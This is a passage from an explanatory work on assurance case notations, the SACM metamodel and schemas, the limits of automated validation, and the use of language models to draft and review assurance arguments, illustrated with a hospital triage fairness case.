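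The study would need to be fairly large. Suppose 40 per cent of readers spot the flaw in one presentation and 60 per cent in another. Researchers would need about 97 readers of the flawed case for each presentation to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the second figure were only 50 per cent, they would need nearly 390 for each. They could recruit fewer people by having each participant read cases about several different systems, but they would need to vary the order, which seems to have affected Selviandro's results.

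The researchers should also decide in advance how to weigh rejecting a sound case against accepting an unsound one, as Holloway's question about unconvincing and falsely convincing arguments implies. A hospital that can easily keep its current triage procedure may prefer a presentation whose readers reject too many sound cases over one whose readers accept too many unsound ones. If the current procedure is dangerous, wrongly rejecting a better one could also harm patients, so the hospital might reasonably choose a different presentation based on the same results.

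## How can an assurance framework be given a formal schema?

To compare presentations fairly, researchers need the same argument in several forms, and a schema makes those forms easier to produce. A schema is a machine-readable definition of the elements, fields and links that a case may contain. Software can then store the triage case once, draw it as a GSN diagram for an engineer or an outline for a board member, and check it against fixed rules. A schema can require every claim to have text, but unlike a formal semantics, it doesn't determine what follows from that text.

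Developers of GSN and CAE wrote the main standard schema, the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), for the Object Management Group (OMG). A metamodel defines the parts from which people can build models, in this case assurance cases. The designer of a simplified framework can store cases directly in SACM, or write a smaller schema and translate the cases into SACM when another tool needs them. The smaller schema is easier to understand, but the translation loses some information.

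### The five components of SACM

| Component | What it defines | Possible use in the triage case |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Names, identifiers, descriptions and notes, which all elements share | The identifier G1, with its text in English and Welsh |
| Assurance case packages | Containers for parts of a case, and ways to join them | One package for the developer and one for the hospital |
| Terminology | Terms and expressions that claims use | The hospital's definition of "urgent" |
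| Artifact | Documents, and the activities, events, people and techniques behind them | The test report, the test run and the person who ran it |
| Argumentation | Claims, references to documents, and the links between them | The argument that the model is fair |

In GSN, the solution "Test report on past cases" is only a label, so software can't use it to identify the file. In SACM, the argument contains an artifact reference, which points to a separate record of the report. That record can give the file's location and link the report to the test run that produced it. If the developer replaces the report, software can find every claim that relied on the old one. However, SACM lets tool makers decide how a record points to an outside file, so a reference that works in one tool may fail in another.

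The terminology component similarly lets terms in a claim point to their definitions. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* uses the claim "Hazard H1 is sufficiently mitigated", where "H1" can point to an entry in the engineers' list of hazards. In the triage case, "urgent" could point to the hospital's written definition wherever it appears. A reviewer could then check that the test report and the main claim use the word in the same sense.

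### Claims, relationships and declarations

SACM has five kinds of link, which it calls asserted relationships. An AssertedInference runs from one or more claims to the claim they support. An AssertedEvidence link runs from a document to a claim, and an AssertedContext link connects a claim to its context. The other two, AssertedArtifactSupport and AssertedArtifactContext, connect documents to each other, as when a test plan supports a test report. An author can mark a relationship as "counter", which turns support into an objection.

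Claims and relationships are both assertions in SACM, because an author who links two claims is asserting that one supports the other. Each assertion carries one of six declarations:

| Declaration | Meaning | Example from the triage case |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted (the default) | The author makes the assertion and supports it | Error rates differ by at most 2 points |
| Needs support | The author has not yet supplied an argument or evidence | Staff correct wrong ratings, before the nurses' exercise takes place |
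| Assumed | The author takes it to be true without evidence | Past cases resemble future patients |
| Axiomatic | It is true without further support | 5.6 minus 4.1 is 1.5 |
| Defeated | Counter-evidence or a counter-argument has overturned it | Staff correct wrong ratings, after hospital records show that they miss most of them |
| As cited | Its status comes from an assertion elsewhere | The developer's copy of the hospital's claim about its staff |

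Declarations on links are especially useful for ethics cases. The weakest step in the triage argument is the inference from the two sub-claims to "treats patient groups fairly". In SACM, the developer can declare both sub-claims "asserted" and the inference "needs support". A reader would then know that evidence supports the figures, but that nobody has yet argued that they amount to fairness. GSN can't show this as directly, because its mark for undeveloped elements applies only to goals and strategies.

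An author can also attach a meta-claim, which is a claim about another assertion. For example, "Any model with these two properties is fair in this department" could be a meta-claim about the inference, with its own supporting argument. It would serve much the same purpose as a side-claim in CAE.

An assertion can carry only one declaration at a time. If a critic defeats an assumption, the author must change "assumed" to "defeated", and the file no longer shows that the claim began as an assumption.

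### Slow uptake and a visual notation

SACM was hard to use at first because it had no visual notation. Engineers had to build a case as a set of software objects, which was tedious and error-prone. Selviandro, Hawkins and Habli's *A Visual Notation for the Representation of Assurance Cases using SACM* describes this lack as a major factor in SACM's slow uptake and reports finding very few public examples of its use in practice.

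Version 1.0 of SACM appeared in June 2015, and version 2.0 replaced it in March 2018 with major changes. In 2019, the best-known tools that advertised SACM support still used the old version. The specification also gave so little guidance that tool makers could interpret it differently and export incompatible files.

Selviandro and colleagues designed a notation that OMG included in version 2.1. It borrows GSN's rectangle for claims and adds a mark for each declaration:

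| Declaration | Mark on a claim |
|---|---|
| Asserted | None |
| Needs support | Three dots at the bottom |
| Assumed | A gap in the bottom edge |
| Axiomatic | A thick line underneath |
| Defeated | A cross over the rectangle |
| As cited | Square brackets around the rectangle |

Similar marks appear on the links, so a cross means "defeated" in both places. A hollow arrowhead or square shows that a link is an objection.

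The worked example is an assurance case for a deep-learning system that reads three-dimensional eye scans. One neural network maps the tissue in the scan, and a second uses the map to recommend one of four referrals. To show how an objection looks, Selviandro and colleagues add counter-evidence against the claim that, in unambiguous regions, the map agrees with one made by hand. A hollow arrow runs from the counter-evidence to the claim, and the claim has a cross over it. In another diagram, a claim about ambiguous regions is marked with three dots because nobody has yet supported it.

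The notation uses the same document icon for evidence and for context. Readers have to tell them apart by the type of link and by position, with evidence below a claim and context beside it. This is demanding for newcomers, since many of the students in Selviandro's experiment did not recognise the icon.

SACM's visual notation did not quickly displace GSN, even in tools built on SACM. In *ACCESS*, Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024) describe ACME, a tool that stores cases in SACM but draws their arguments in GSN. They planned to add SACM's notation to encourage wider adoption. Their approach suggests that SACM may be more useful as a storage format, which most readers never see, than as a visual notation.

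### Translating GSN into SACM

The group that maintains GSN publishes an official translation in SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM*, with both a description and conversion code. These are the main correspondences:

| GSN | SACM |
|---|---|
| Goal | Claim, asserted |
| Undeveloped goal | Claim, needs support |
| Goal with blanks to fill in | Abstract claim |
| Assumption | Claim, assumed |
| Justification | Claim, axiomatic |
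| Context that explains something | Claim, axiomatic |
| Context that refers to a document | Artifact reference |
| Solution | Artifact reference |
| Strategy | Argument reasoning, a note attached to an inference |
| SupportedBy, between goals | AssertedInference, reversed |
| SupportedBy, from goal to solution | AssertedEvidence, reversed |
| InContextOf | AssertedContext, reversed |
| Away goal | Claim that cites another claim |

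The links reverse because the two schemes describe the same relationship from opposite ends. GSN's arrow means "is supported by" and runs from the conclusion to its support. SACM's arrow runs from the support to the conclusion:

```
GSN:    G2   -- SupportedBy ------->  Sn1
SACM:   Sn1  -- AssertedEvidence -->  G2
```

The argument is the same in both, but a converter must reverse the direction of every link. Otherwise, the triage file would show the model's fairness as evidence for its error rates.

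Strategies are harder to translate. In GSN, a strategy is a box in the chain between a goal and its sub-goals. In SACM, the corresponding note hangs on the link itself, so the converter has to find all the arrows that touch the strategy and merge them into one inference:

```
GSN:    G1 -- SupportedBy --> S1
        S1 -- SupportedBy --> G2
        S1 -- SupportedBy --> G3

SACM:   AssertedInference
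          source:     G2, G3
          target:     G1
          reasoning:  S1
```

In this case SACM's structure fits GSN's meaning better than GSN's own drawing does, because SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) treats the three arrows as one indivisible inference and SACM stores a single inference. But when a goal has two strategies, GSN requires both lines of argument, while the conversion code creates a separate inference for each without recording that the goal needs both.

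Translating GSN justifications into SACM as axiomatic claims is a problem for ethics cases. A GSN justification only gives the author's reasons, but *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* describes an axiomatic claim as a well-agreed fact that needs no further support. If the triage developer writes "A gap of 2 points is small enough to be fair" as a justification, the translation makes a disputed moral judgement look like an agreed fact. The developer can avoid this by writing the statement as a goal, which would become an ordinary SACM claim that people can support or challenge.

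The conversion code also departs from SCSC's description in places. The description makes explanatory context axiomatic, but the code sets no declaration for it. The code does not handle a goal that is undeveloped and still has blanks to fill in, although GSN allows both marks together. It also drops the mark from an undeveloped strategy and leaves the strategy's note attached to nothing. Because "asserted" is the default, these gaps tend to make an unfinished argument look finished. A team that imports GSN diagrams should therefore search for claims with nothing beneath them and not rely on the declarations alone.

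The code also accepts a strategy linked directly to a solution, which GSN forbids. A successful translation into SACM therefore doesn't show that the original diagram followed GSN's rules.

OMG's *Mappings from existing industrial notations for assurance cases*, a proposed annex to SACM 2.4, gives a different mapping. It treats every context as an artifact, even one that only explains a term. It keeps strategies as separate elements in the chain, which makes conversion easier but breaks the single inference into several links. It also converts GSN's Challenges arrow, which SCSC's translation leaves out, into a counter relationship. Two tools could both support SACM but represent "Trained staff use the model in one emergency department" differently, one as a claim and the other as a document. Anyone exchanging files therefore needs to specify the mapping as well as the version of SACM.

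### An illustrative schema for a simplified framework

The schema below is an illustration, not the TEA platform's own data model. It uses TEA's original five element types and adds assumptions. The file contains a list of elements and a list of links, and each element has these fields:

| Field | Required for | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| id | Every element | A letter and a number, unique within the case |
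| type | Every element | goal_claim, property_claim, strategy, evidence, context or assumption |
| text | Every element | Any text that is not blank |
| status | Evidence | missing, partial or complete |
| source | Evidence that is partial or complete | The name and version of a document |

The status field replaces the red, amber and green of a traffic-light diagram. It is separate from the type field, so software can colour the boxes by status or type.

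Each link has a starting element, a kind and a destination. The permitted links follow the Alan Turing Institute's original rules, with assumptions treated like context:

| From | supported_by may lead to | in_context_of may lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Goal claim | Strategy, property claim | Context, assumption |
| Strategy | Property claim | Context, assumption |
| Property claim | Property claim, evidence | Context, assumption |
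| Evidence, context or assumption | Nothing | Nothing |

To follow TEA's later rules, a designer would only have to add "strategy" to the list of things that may support a property claim.

Six constraints apply to the whole case:

1. The case has exactly one goal claim, which is its main claim.
2. No two elements share an identifier, and every link joins two elements that exist.
3. Every link appears in the table of permitted links.
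4. No chain of supported_by links returns to its starting point.
5. Every claim with no other claim beneath it has at least one item of evidence that is partial or complete.
6. A chain of links connects the main claim to every other element.

Constraint 4 is necessary because links stored in a separate list can form loops, which TEA's tree structure does not allow. Constraint 6 catches evidence that someone has added to the file but not connected to the argument.

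An ordinary schema file can check the fields of each element separately, but a short program has to examine the whole case to detect loops or disconnected evidence.

### One valid case and one rejected link

This file encodes part of the triage example, with the main claim and the branch about error rates:

```
{
  "elements": [
    { "id": "G1", "type": "goal_claim",
      "text": "The triage model treats patient groups fairly." },

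    { "id": "C1", "type": "context",
      "text": "Trained staff use the model in one
               emergency department." },

    { "id": "S1", "type": "strategy",
      "text": "Argument over the model's errors and their
               correction by staff" },

    { "id": "P1", "type": "property_claim",
      "text": "The rates at which the model wrongly rates urgent
               patients non-urgent differ by at most 2 percentage
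               points between the groups." },

    { "id": "A1", "type": "assumption",
      "text": "Past cases resemble the patients the department
               will receive." },

    { "id": "E1", "type": "evidence",
      "text": "Test report on past cases",
      "status": "complete",
      "source": "Triage test report, version 1" }
  ],

  "links": [
    { "from": "G1", "kind": "in_context_of", "to": "C1" },
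    { "from": "G1", "kind": "supported_by",  "to": "S1" },
    { "from": "S1", "kind": "supported_by",  "to": "P1" },
    { "from": "P1", "kind": "in_context_of", "to": "A1" },
    { "from": "P1", "kind": "supported_by",  "to": "E1" }
  ]
}
```

(The longer texts run over several lines for readability. A real file would keep each on one line.)

The file satisfies all six constraints. Suppose the developer now tries to strengthen the main claim by linking it straight to the test report:

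```
{ "from": "G1", "kind": "supported_by", "to": "E1" }

REJECTED (constraint 3): G1 is a goal claim and E1 is evidence.
A goal claim may link only to strategies and property claims
for support.
```

GSN would accept the same link, so the rejection means only that the author has not named a property first, not that the reasoning is bad. The developer can satisfy the rule by citing the report under P1, as the file already does. The developer could also attach the report to a new property claim that reads "The test report shows that the model is fair". The software would accept this claim, even though it skips the step that the rule was meant to expose.

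### From the illustrative schema to SACM

Following SCSC's description, the valid triage file becomes the following set of SACM elements:

```
Claim G1                 asserted
Claim P1                 asserted
Claim A1                 assumed
Claim C1                 axiomatic
ArgumentReasoning S1
ArtifactReference E1     points to the test report

AssertedInference        source P1    target G1    reasoning S1
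AssertedEvidence         source E1    target P1
AssertedContext          source A1    target P1
AssertedContext          source C1    target G1
```

All the statements survive, but several distinctions do not:

| In the illustrative schema | After translation |
|---|---|
| Goal claims and property claims have different types | Both are claims |
| Evidence can be missing, partial or complete | A claim without evidence needs support, but SACM has no declaration for partial evidence |
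| Context has one type | The converter must decide whether it is a claim or refers to a document |
| A goal claim can't link to evidence | Any claim can link to evidence |

The last change is easy to overlook because it removes nothing from the file. SACM allows evidence to support any claim, so someone could open the translated case in another tool and add the link from E1 to G1 that the original software rejected. Converting the case back would then produce an invalid file.

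The translation also gives C1 a stronger status. In the original, "Trained staff use the model in one emergency department" limits the main claim. As an axiomatic claim, it reads like an established fact, although the hospital may not have checked whether all its staff are trained.

SACM partly remedies this with tagged values, which are extra labels that an author or a program can attach to an element. SCSC's code uses one to preserve GSN's "public" mark. A converter could similarly label G1 "goal claim" and E1 "partial". The original software could then use the labels to rebuild its own file, but another tool might not be able to interpret them, and nothing would require it to enforce the rules behind them.

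### What validation does not show

The valid triage file contains only half the argument. Its strategy mentions correction by staff, but the file omits both the claim about staff and the report on the nurses' exercise. It still passes validation because no constraint compares the text of a strategy with the claims beneath it. A developer could therefore remove an awkward branch from a case without causing an error.

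The text of a claim can also be irrelevant. SCSC gives the example of arguing that a system is safe because the sky is blue. If the developer replaced the text of P1 with "The sky is blue", the file would remain valid.

SCSC's guidance places checks of form early in a review. Once reviewers understand the argument, they should look for faults of form such as loops and unsupported claims. They then check whether the author has explained enough, criticise the reasoning and audit the evidence. SCSC expects software to help with the checks of form, which need the least judgement. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* likewise says that the tool it describes can't guarantee a compelling case.

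Software can check more of an assurance case if it can read the evidence itself. In the ACME tool, an engineer can attach a rule to the record of a document. For example, a rule for the power supply of a sensor on an underwater vehicle opens a spreadsheet of component failures and calculates a measure of how well the design avoids or controls dangerous faults. The result must be above 0.9, and the rows that Wei and colleagues print give about 0.93. If an engineer later changes the spreadsheet and the result falls too low, the tool marks the problem in the assurance case.

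Checks like this might save a lot of time. Wei and colleagues asked three engineers with similar expertise to develop the same subsystem. Over the five stages that all three completed, the engineer working by hand took 505 minutes, the one using general modelling software took 185, and the one using ACME took 83. But only one engineer used each method, so the difference may partly reflect the engineers themselves. The study also didn't measure whether the resulting cases were sound.

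A rule's usefulness depends on what its author chose to check. An obvious rule for the triage case would check that the two error rates in the test report differ by at most 2 percentage points. The current report would pass, despite its small sample. A better rule would apply the limit to the upper end of the 95 per cent interval for the difference, and the current report would fail. Neither rule could test whether the limit itself is fair.

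## Can one case serve both lay readers and automated checks?

Behind the TEA platform's simplified diagrams is a supposed trade-off between precision and comprehension, which has the form of a short argument:

1. A more precise notation needs more symbols and rules.
2. More symbols and rules make a case harder for untrained readers to understand.
3. Therefore, a more precise notation is harder for untrained readers to understand.

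Each premise is partly true. Even if both were entirely true, the conclusion would matter only to people who have to read the precise notation, and software can display a case in a different form from the one it stores.

### Does precision need more symbols?

A notation can add rules without adding symbols. The strict version of CAE uses the same basic shapes as Adelard's looser version, but is more precise because it has more rules. Holloway's LISP notation shows the exact scope of every context using only brackets. Many rules also apply only to the author, so readers benefit when the author follows GSN's ban on loops, even if they have never heard of it.

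Making an argument more precise often means adding a sentence. The triage argument becomes more precise if it includes "Any model with these two properties treats patient groups fairly in this department", and a patient needs no training to understand that sentence or disagree with it.

The premise is true of distinctions that readers have to see. A SACM diagram, for example, must show each claim's declaration, though the author can still choose between an icon, which readers have to learn, and a written label, which takes up more space.

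### What does formality cost readers?

The second premise has less evidence than one might expect. In *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders*, Kuramitsu (2015) reports that after a lecture of about an hour on GSN, none of the participants in a software project had difficulty reading the diagrams. However, the participants were a programmer, a systems engineer and a university instructor, they used only four kinds of element, and nobody tested their understanding. An hour may not be enough for a patient representative, and most members of the public would not give that much time.

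The size of a case may be a bigger obstacle to readers than its symbols. According to *Safety Case Development*, the volume of low-level analysis can obscure the main argument. *Trusta* (2023) mentions that a typical case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to 400 other documents. A simpler notation doesn't shorten such a case and can lengthen it, because anyone writing a case in TEA has to copy a claim that supports two others.

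Free text has drawbacks too: it can be ambiguous, its cross-references interrupt the argument, and software can't easily check it. But Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues (2024) argue in *I came, I saw, I certified* that fully formal notations are unmanageable in industry, where engineers typically write free text because it is flexible and they needn't learn anything new. They therefore call for new representations that balance flexibility with verifiability, but concede that anything short of a fully formal notation would still rely partly on heuristics and text analysis.

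Their trade-off differs slightly from the one in the argument above, because flexibility mainly helps the author and can make the reader's work harder. A lay reader may prefer a rigid outline to an engineer's free-flowing report.

### One stored case, several views

The main reply to the trade-off argument is that readers needn't see what the checker uses. *Hierarchical Safety Cases* (Denney and Whiteside, 2012) extends GSN so that people can view one case at different levels of detail. *Tool support for assurance case development* (Denney and Pai, 2022) describes AdvoCATE, which combines this hierarchy with queries, views and automated verification. Denney and Pai have used it for unmanned aircraft. *SmartGSN* (Odu, Méndez Beltrán and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that writes a structured prose version while the user draws a GSN diagram, and can also turn structured prose into a diagram.

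*Automated Assurance Cases* explains how a query produces a view. The software keeps the elements that match the query and replaces the others with "concealment nodes", which show that something is missing. Suppose a patient representative asks for all the goals in the triage case that mention patients:

```
G1: The triage model treats patient groups fairly.
|
|-- (1 element hidden)
|
+-- (1 element hidden)
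    |
    |-- G2: The rates at which the model wrongly rates urgent
    |   |   patients non-urgent differ by at most 2 percentage
    |   |   points between the groups.
    |   |
    |   +-- (2 elements hidden)
    |
    +-- (2 elements hidden)
```

This is easy to read, but one of the two elements hidden under G2 is the assumption that past cases resemble future patients. The representative can see that something is hidden, but not that the developer has left it unproved. A tool could reduce this risk by always showing any assumption, unsupported claim or unanswered objection beneath a claim that it displays. This rule would make some views longer and could protect readers only from weaknesses the author had recorded.

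Views can also become inconsistent. If software generates every view from the stored case, a change to the case updates them all, but a plain-language summary is usually separate text. If the developer relaxed the limit from 2 points to 3.4, patients might still read in the summary that the error rates are "almost the same". The software could flag any summary older than the claim it describes, but a person would still have to rewrite it. Someone may also have copied the old view into a slide or leaflet that the software can't reach.

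The stored case can become outdated when the system changes, leaving all the views consistent with one another but wrong. Viger, Murphy and colleagues note in *Supporting Change Impact Assessment with LLMs* that people often have to work out by hand how an update affects a case, which is expensive and error-prone.

### A case that several parties revised

In Kuramitsu's project on ASPEN, an online service where university students wrote and submitted programming exercises, different groups shared one GSN case. Kuramitsu owned the service, two outside firms developed and operated it, and an instructor from another institution represented its users. They revised the case 40 times during the project, and it grew from 4 elements to 134.

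The software recorded who had written each element. Anyone could attach a rebuttal to someone else's claim or evidence, and the parties then met to settle the conflict. Kuramitsu called rebuttals "risks" to make people more willing to raise them. For example, the developer claimed that the service would never lose students' programs, because it kept them in a version-control repository. The operator objected that there were no backups in case a disk failed. It was too late to change the storage design, so the operator agreed to make regular backups.

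The operator raised nine rebuttals against the developer's claims, and that review led to ten revisions. The review of the operator's own claims led to only two. The users could read the diagram, but they lacked the knowledge to criticise those claims and trusted the operator's expertise.

Later, the server failed during a class. The operator suspected software bugs and took three weeks to discover that traffic had risen too fast for the service to add capacity. The case had claimed that the servers could scale, but the operator had never tested this with real traffic and nobody had objected. The context of the top goal also wrongly assumed that 100 students would submit work from home, so at most 5 would use the service at the same time. In fact, about 40 students in a classroom had connected at once.

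That assumption was in the most prominent part of the diagram, so displaying an assumption is not enough, and someone also has to compare it with how people actually use the system. The instructor was probably better placed to do this than either firm, and a direct question such as "Will your students all work from home?" might have exposed the mistake. A good lay view would therefore highlight assumptions that its readers can check from their own experience.

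Access to the case still helped the users. When the operator asked the instructor to stop students from connecting at the same time, the instructor pointed to the claim about scaling and asked for more servers. The service eventually got extra capacity for classroom use.

Kuramitsu's method treated any claim without a rebuttal as approved by all the parties, who then shared some responsibility for it. That gives two competing firms a reason to read each other's claims carefully, but it would be dangerous in an ethics case. Patients who say nothing about a triage model may never have seen the case or may not know what to ask, so a hospital shouldn't count their silence as agreement. *Ethical assurance* sets a better standard, under which a case should use plain language and also enable "active enquiry from stakeholders". To meet that standard, a lay view needs a way to send objections to the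 stored case and somebody with a duty to answer them.

### Language models as authors

If language models could write and explain formal cases with little human effort, the extra work that precision requires would matter less. *Trusta* combined language models with formal methods in 2023, and a year later SmartGSN used GPT-4 models to draft GSN cases from argument patterns. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) found 14 works of this kind, eight of which tested whether the idea worked. Some tests asked models questions about notations that online manuals already answered. Others checked whether models could reproduce published examples, which the models might have seen in training. Graydon and Lehman concluded that none of the studies had shown that the idea worked.

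More recently, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, built an agent that uses a company's own documents to write cases for the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act. The agent takes one legal requirement and a short product description, searches the documents, refines its searches, and writes a case in CAE form as structured data. A standard program then repairs formatting errors. For a wildfire monitoring system, the agent wrote 70 cases covering seven requirements.

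Of the 356 items of evidence in those cases, 307 (86 per cent) cited a source. Ikhwantri and colleagues point out that this measures traceability, not correctness. Citing a test report on version 1 of the triage model would count even if the claim concerned version 2. They treat the other 49 items as a sign of gaps in the company's documentation, but the agent may have missed some documents.

They also trained a small model to judge whether one statement supports another. The best version was right 88 per cent of the time when tested on an independent auditor's records, but there were only 24 test pairs. The product owner, who was also a co-author, agreed with only 42 per cent of a sample of that version's decisions. These results are a weak basis for letting software decide whether evidence supports a claim.

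Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, compared cases by people with cases by GPT-4o. They represented each case as a graph, with text in the boxes and links between them, and paired each human-written box with the most similar model-written one. These were the results for the two collections that contained both kinds of case:

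| Collection | Human-written boxes with a match | Agreement on links (F1, from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 99% | 0.18 |
| Second | 75% | 0.50 |

The figures don't establish Ikhwantri and Marijan's conclusion that the model captured content more reliably than structure, though it is plausible. Their formula has no minimum similarity for a match, and the average similarity of the text was about 0.04 to 0.11 on a scale where 1 means identical. The 75 per cent may therefore reflect little more than the number of boxes, since the model wrote about 17 per case in that collection and people wrote about 24. Poor matching of boxes could also explain the low agreement on links. The original data contained no links for the model's cases, so the researchers had GPT-4o add them afterwards.

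They also trained programs to tell human-written cases from model-written ones, and the best were right about 97 per cent of the time. But 39 of the 46 human-written cases came from one drone project, which contributed no model-written cases, so the programs may partly have learned to recognise that project.

GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and current models are much more capable, so they probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. But better models don't answer Graydon and Lehman's objection that the thinking is the hard part and that automating "some typing" may save little. In the ASPEN project, the most costly task was providing evidence, not writing the boxes. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, suggests that people may produce good cases because they struggle with them. If so, a developer who accepts a fluent draft may miss problems that writing it would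 have revealed, such as the triage developer's failure to test whether nurses correct errors equally often in both groups.

### Language models as reviewers

In 2025, *LLMs as Judges* tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as reviewers of four GSN cases. The researchers first converted the diagrams into structured prose, which they considered easier for the models to process. They asked for separate reviews of the argument's coherence, form, clarity and weaknesses. They used three styles of prompt: a bare request, one with step-by-step instructions, and one that added a worked example. With five runs of each combination, the models produced 960 reviews.

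The models gave the cases similar average scores, between 2.5 and 3.75 on a scale from 1 (perfect) to 5. But they agreed on individual ratings about as often as chance would predict. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. One of the researchers then scored the reviews for usefulness, coherence and detail, again with 1 as the best score. DeepSeek-R1's reviews averaged 1.95 when it had instructions and an example, while GPT-4o's averaged 3.59 when it was given only the request.

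Many of the models' errors concerned matters that an ordinary program can check:

| Error in the reviews | Could simple software prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Missed some goals that had no support | Yes, by listing claims with nothing beneath them |
| Missed some duplicated identifiers | Yes, by comparing all the identifiers |
| Referred to elements that didn't exist | Yes, by looking them up in the stored case |
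| Criticised outside documents that the model had not received | Partly, by supplying the documents |
| Gave vague suggestions | No |

In one safety case for an infusion pump, two goals had the label G3. Gemini flagged both as unsupported, although one had support. A formal schema would have rejected the duplicate label before any model processed the case, so storing cases in a precise format can make a model's review more reliable.

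Language models are more useful for objections that depend on meaning. When a driving system's case used the same operating logs to support a claim about design and a claim about operation, DeepSeek-R1 generated the objection that the logs might not cover both. Checking the case's form alone could not produce this objection, but a person still has to decide whether it is sound.

People don't find that decision easy either. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) reanalysed two experts' ratings of 171 model-written objections to cases for a car's cruise control and the Large Hadron Collider. The experts had rated how well each objection identified a flaw, located it and explained why it mattered. Their agreement ranged from slightly below chance to moderate, with a kappa of at most 0.44. For the explanations in the cruise control objections,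 they gave the same rating to 42 of 75, about as many as expected by chance.

Rohlinger and colleagues trained software on the ratings that the experts agreed on. The software might make future ratings more consistent, but consistent ratings can still be inaccurate, and the objections that experts disagree about may be the ones that most need discussion.

Using a second language model as the judge is also risky. In the wildfire study, a judge model rated one classifier's explanations about 3.2 out of 5, while the product owner rated them about 2. If one model wrote the lay summary of a case and another approved it, both might favour explanations that merely sound right. A safer tool would attach the identifier of a stored element to each sentence of the summary, so that readers could check the sentence against the case.

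### Which presentation suits which reader?

A developer needs the full notation, including its marks for unfinished and disputed parts, because the case is a working document. Colouring the boxes by the state of their evidence helps a team plan its work. The developer should run the automated checks after every change. Strict CAE is a good choice for an ethics case because of its side-claims.

A regulator has to decide whether the whole argument is good enough, often for a system that others know better. A short narrative with an overview diagram suits this task, as long as it includes the side-claims, assumptions and unresolved objections. The regulator should also receive the stored case so its staff can open any branch and run their own checks.

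Auditors compare claims with documents, so a table is more convenient for them than a diagram. Each row can give a claim, its evidence, the version of the system, the date and the person responsible. Queries can then find every claim that relies on an old report. An auditor shouldn't work only from a view the developer has chosen, because it may leave out the records that most need checking.

An affected member of the public usually wants to know what the system will do to people like them, what could go wrong and how to object. Labelled prose is probably the best starting point, although no experiment has compared these presentations for such readers. For the triage case, it might look like this:

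```
WHAT THE HOSPITAL CLAIMS
The model treats both groups of patients fairly when trained
staff use it in this department. [G1, C1]

WHY
- In a test on past patients, the model wrongly rated 41 of
  1,000 urgent patients in one group as non-urgent, and 56 of
  1,000 in the other. [G2, Sn1]
- In an exercise, 36 of 40 nurses corrected a planted error.
  [G3, Sn2]

WHAT THE HOSPITAL HAS NOT SHOWN
- That future patients will be like the past ones. [A1]
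- That the true gap is within its limit of 2 percentage
  points. [G4]
- That nurses correct errors equally often in both groups.
  [New objection to S1]
- That a gap of 2 points is small enough to be fair.
  [New objection to S1]

TO OBJECT
Give the label of the statement you disagree with. The hospital
will record your objection in the case and publish its reply.
```

The labels let a patient challenge the same claim that the developer's software checks, without learning the notation's symbols. But the ASPEN users had no way to judge the operator's claims, even though they could read them. So the hospital should also give patients access to an independent specialist who can help them turn a worry into a specific objection.
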